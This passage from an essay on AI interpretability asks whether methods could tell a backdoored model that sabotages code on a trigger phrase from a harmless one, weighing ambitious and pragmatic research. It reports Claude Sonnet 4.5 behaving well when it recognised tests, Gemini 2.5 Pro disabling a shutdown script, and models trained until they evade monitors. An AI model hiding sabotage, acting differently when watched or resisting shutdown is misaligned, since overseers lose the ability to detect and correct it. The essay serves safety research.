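However, an explanation could be as long as an encyclopaedia and still be useful if people could look up the part they needed, although ruling out B's habit would mean checking every entry. Single abilities can also have short explanations. A few lines of trigonometry describe most of what the modular-addition network does, though they leave about 5 per cent of the variation in its scores unexplained, as Hendrycks and Hiscott would expect. The weight-sparse models give some support to both sides. Their circuits are much smaller than those of ordinary models, so a readable network is possible, but the sparse models need far more computation for the same ability.

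Another reply is that partial understanding has been enough for much of biology. In the interview with O'Reilly, Ameisen said that models are grown rather than written, so his team studies them the way biologists study a mouse, by seeing which parts become active and switching some of them off. Biologists know a great deal about mice without fully understanding them. The newsletter Hyperdimensional adds that interpretability researchers have an advantage because they can read every number in a network, while biologists often struggle to get data.

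Hendrycks and Hiscott use biology too, pointing out that nobody could understand an organism by starting from subatomic particles. But biologists also study cells and genes, which lie between particles and whole animals, so the analogy supports studying parts at some intermediate level. Hendrycks and Hiscott favour something similar. Their preferred method, representation engineering, involves finding meaningful patterns of activity across many neurons and changing them, for example to make a model more honest. They are arguing more about the level at which to study a network's internals than about whether to study them.

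Doctors test a drug on patients even when they know how it works, because they don't understand the body well enough to rule out side effects. Similarly, a partial account of B might explain much of what it does without ruling out sabotage.

### Years of work and their results

Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue from the field's record. They say that despite more than a decade of effort, the returns have been "roughly nonexistent". Some of their examples are damaging:

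- Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that supposedly determined a network's decision. In 2020 researchers found that the maps barely changed when they randomised some of the network's layers.
- A neuron in BERT seemed to have a clear meaning until researchers tried a different dataset, on which it responded most strongly to other kinds of sentence.
- Researchers spent months finding the parts of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, that were involved in one task. Those parts did worse when the format of the task changed slightly.

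The first example is weak evidence about whether anyone can recover an algorithm, because a saliency map shows which inputs matter rather than the steps the model takes with them. The other two are more relevant and consistent with later studies of circuits and features.

Stanford's *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* calls this view of the record unfair and lists useful results. In 2013, two researchers developed the best image classifier of its time with the help of a method for tracing decisions back to the input. The discovery of induction heads later led to better state space models, a rival design to the transformer. These cases refute the claim that interpretability has produced no useful results, but they don't show that anyone could rule out a hidden trigger in a model. They concern building better models, which is possible with a partial or even slightly wrong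 account of how a model works. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, an earlier sceptical essay, concedes that most mechanistic work was not yet meant to be useful.

Interpretability research since Hendrycks and Hiscott wrote in May 2025 includes the weight-sparse circuits, Cammarata's work on neurons and the descriptions of activations that helped Anthropic find faulty training data. The record has improved, but none of this work comes close to a complete account of a large model.

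### Choosing methods by their results

Nanda and his team at Google DeepMind draw a different conclusion from the same record. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), they explain why they no longer aim to reverse-engineer networks completely. They now start from a goal that matters for safety, which they call a North Star. They then choose a proxy task that can be measured on today's models and would give evidence of progress towards that goal. They try the simplest methods first and usually drop a line of work that shows no promise after about two weeks.

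The DeepMind team's main example is an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to zero in Anthropic's tests, but it had also become better at recognising tests and behaved well when it recognised one. When researchers at Anthropic subtracted a direction associated with this awareness from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8 per cent. They did not need to know how Sonnet recognises a test to do this. The direction might also include concepts related to misbehaviour, so that subtracting it caused the misbehaviour instead of revealing it, but the DeepMind team thinks this is unlikely.

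In another case, the simplest method, reading the model's written reasoning, was enough. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of mathematics problems. The DeepMind team found from its reasoning that the model was confused about which of two instructions took priority. When they told it that shutting down came first, it always complied.

The DeepMind team thinks proxy tasks would have saved it time on sparse autoencoders. During 2024 its researchers improved how accurately autoencoders reconstructed activations, without knowing how useful the improvement was. They learned more by testing whether the features made better classifiers. They imagine readers asking whether they are giving up, and answer, "Maybe? In a strictly technical sense yes". They don't think complete reverse-engineering is necessary for making advanced AI go well.

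The main danger of this approach is that a measure becomes less informative once people optimise for it (Goodhart's law). The team gives the example of a lie detector that works only when a model writes something like "I should lie now". It would do very well on a benchmark full of such admissions but fail on a model that deceives strategically. *Balancing Rigor and Utility* endorses the team's change of direction but sees this risk throughout the team's approach. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026) argues that a field which measures both understanding and successful intervention will end up caring only about successful intervention.

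Joshi and colleagues argue that a proxy is informative only if it rules out explanations that would fail on the real goal. They therefore attribute the poor results of autoencoder probes on unfamiliar data to training examples that did not determine which features should carry over, rather than to the autoencoders themselves.

A pragmatic team looking for models like B might plant triggers in other models, see which methods find them, and apply the best method to B. This would work if B's trigger resembled the planted ones. The DeepMind team recommends constantly looking for ways a proxy like this could mislead and replacing it when it does. This is sensible, but if the method wrongly cleared B, nothing would alert the team testing B until somebody used the trigger phrase.

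But Gao's tests have the same weakness, because they also use sampled prompts, which may not include the phrase. Until someone has a complete account, researchers taking the ambitious route also have to rely on performance in the cases they tried.

A more general objection is that nobody could have predicted the uses of Newton's or Darwin's work, so a rule of dropping unpromising ideas after two weeks may discourage the most important discoveries. The DeepMind team accepts that this might be true and wants part of the field to follow its curiosity, but thinks too many researchers already do.

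### A portfolio of unreliable methods

In his earlier essay, Nanda argued that without major breakthroughs, neither interpretability nor black-box testing will reliably show that a superintelligent system is safe. By "reliably" he meant something like a 99.9 per cent chance of preventing a catastrophe. He accused advocates of interpretability of "an isolated demand for rigor", because they saw the flaws in black-box methods but assumed their own methods had none as serious. He recommended combining methods whose errors are as independent as possible, so that one may catch what another misses.

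One objection is that the errors may become less independent as developers use the methods. If a company keeps changing its model until no monitor raises an alarm, it may end up with a model that evades all of them. Some commenters on Gao's essay think that this limits what pragmatic methods can achieve, and that methods based on a real understanding of the model would be harder to evade.

Amodei suggests limiting the problem by treating interpretability like a hidden test set. He says developers should be very hesitant to train a production model on what interpretability tools find. They should also avoid consulting the tools too often during one training run, because each time they act on a result, a little information about the test leaks into training. This argument requires internal evidence that hasn't been corrupted by training, but not a complete account of the algorithm. It applies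 equally to a simple probe, so it supports looking inside a model more than it supports recovering the model's algorithm.

### Who has changed their mind

Nanda has changed his view the most. He writes that he used to believe interpretability was the only realistic path to highly reliable safeguards, a position he now criticises. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he called himself "a big convert to probes", which he described as simple, boring and effective. The interviewer, Robert Wiblin, summarised Nanda as thinking that the most ambitious vision he once had for the field was "probably dead".

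Others have become more hopeful. Cammarata had left the field pessimistic about its prospects, according to Hyperdimensional, but later came to think that most neurons are readable. A self-described sceptic who had dismissed much of the early work as "just-so stories" wrote in December 2025 that the research had become noticeably more rigorous.

Cammarata's essay does not seem to have changed the minds of the leading figures on either side. Nanda called it "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK, and a post quoted by thezvi lists Gao among the interpretability researchers who thought it merely fine. The sceptics saw DeepMind's change of direction as confirmation of their view. A commenter on the DeepMind team's essay, who links to *The Misguided Quest* as their own work, called the outcome "entirely foreseeable".

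### What would tell the two models apart

The arguments differ most clearly in what each method would need in order to distinguish B from A:

| Method | What it would need |
|---|---|
| Black-box tests | The phrase, or a prompt similar enough to affect B's answers |
| Reading written reasoning | The phrase, and a model that writes down what it is doing |
| Probes | The phrase, and sabotage that resembles the probe's training examples |
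| Tracing training data | Access to the data, and examples in it that taught B the habit |
| Features and circuits | A way to find the responsible parts while they are inactive |
| Deleting whatever nobody understands | A model that is still useful afterwards |
| Proof | A formal definition of sabotage, and a method that works on large models |

Testers are unlikely to find the phrase by chance. If one ordinary prompt in a billion contained it, they would need about three billion random prompts for a 95 per cent chance of including it. If the phrase were five tokens chosen at random from a vocabulary of 50,000, it would be one of about 3 × 10²³ possible phrases. Testers would do better if B became slightly more likely to sabotage code as a prompt came to resemble the phrase. Jones and colleagues' forecasting method might then detect the rising risk before any sabotage occurred.

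Most internal methods have the same difficulty, since they also study the model while it processes particular prompts. The attribution graphs of A and B for an ordinary coding request would look alike. A probe is more useful as a monitor after release than as a test before it. A popular model may receive billions of prompts a day, so a phrase that occurs once in a billion prompts would soon turn up, and the probe could raise an alarm even if no one had known what to look for. The alarm would come too late to prevent the first case, but perhaps in time to prevent later ones.

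If the company did not know the trigger phrase and had not found its source in the training data, it would need to read the mechanism from the weights, delete everything it did not understand, or prove that no input leads to sabotage in order to rule out the trigger before release. Ambitious researchers hope for results like these, but nobody can yet produce them for a large language model.

If B began as a copy of A, the company in this example could also compare their weights to see where they differ and so where to look. Real developers usually lack this advantage because they have only one model and no harmless version to compare it with.
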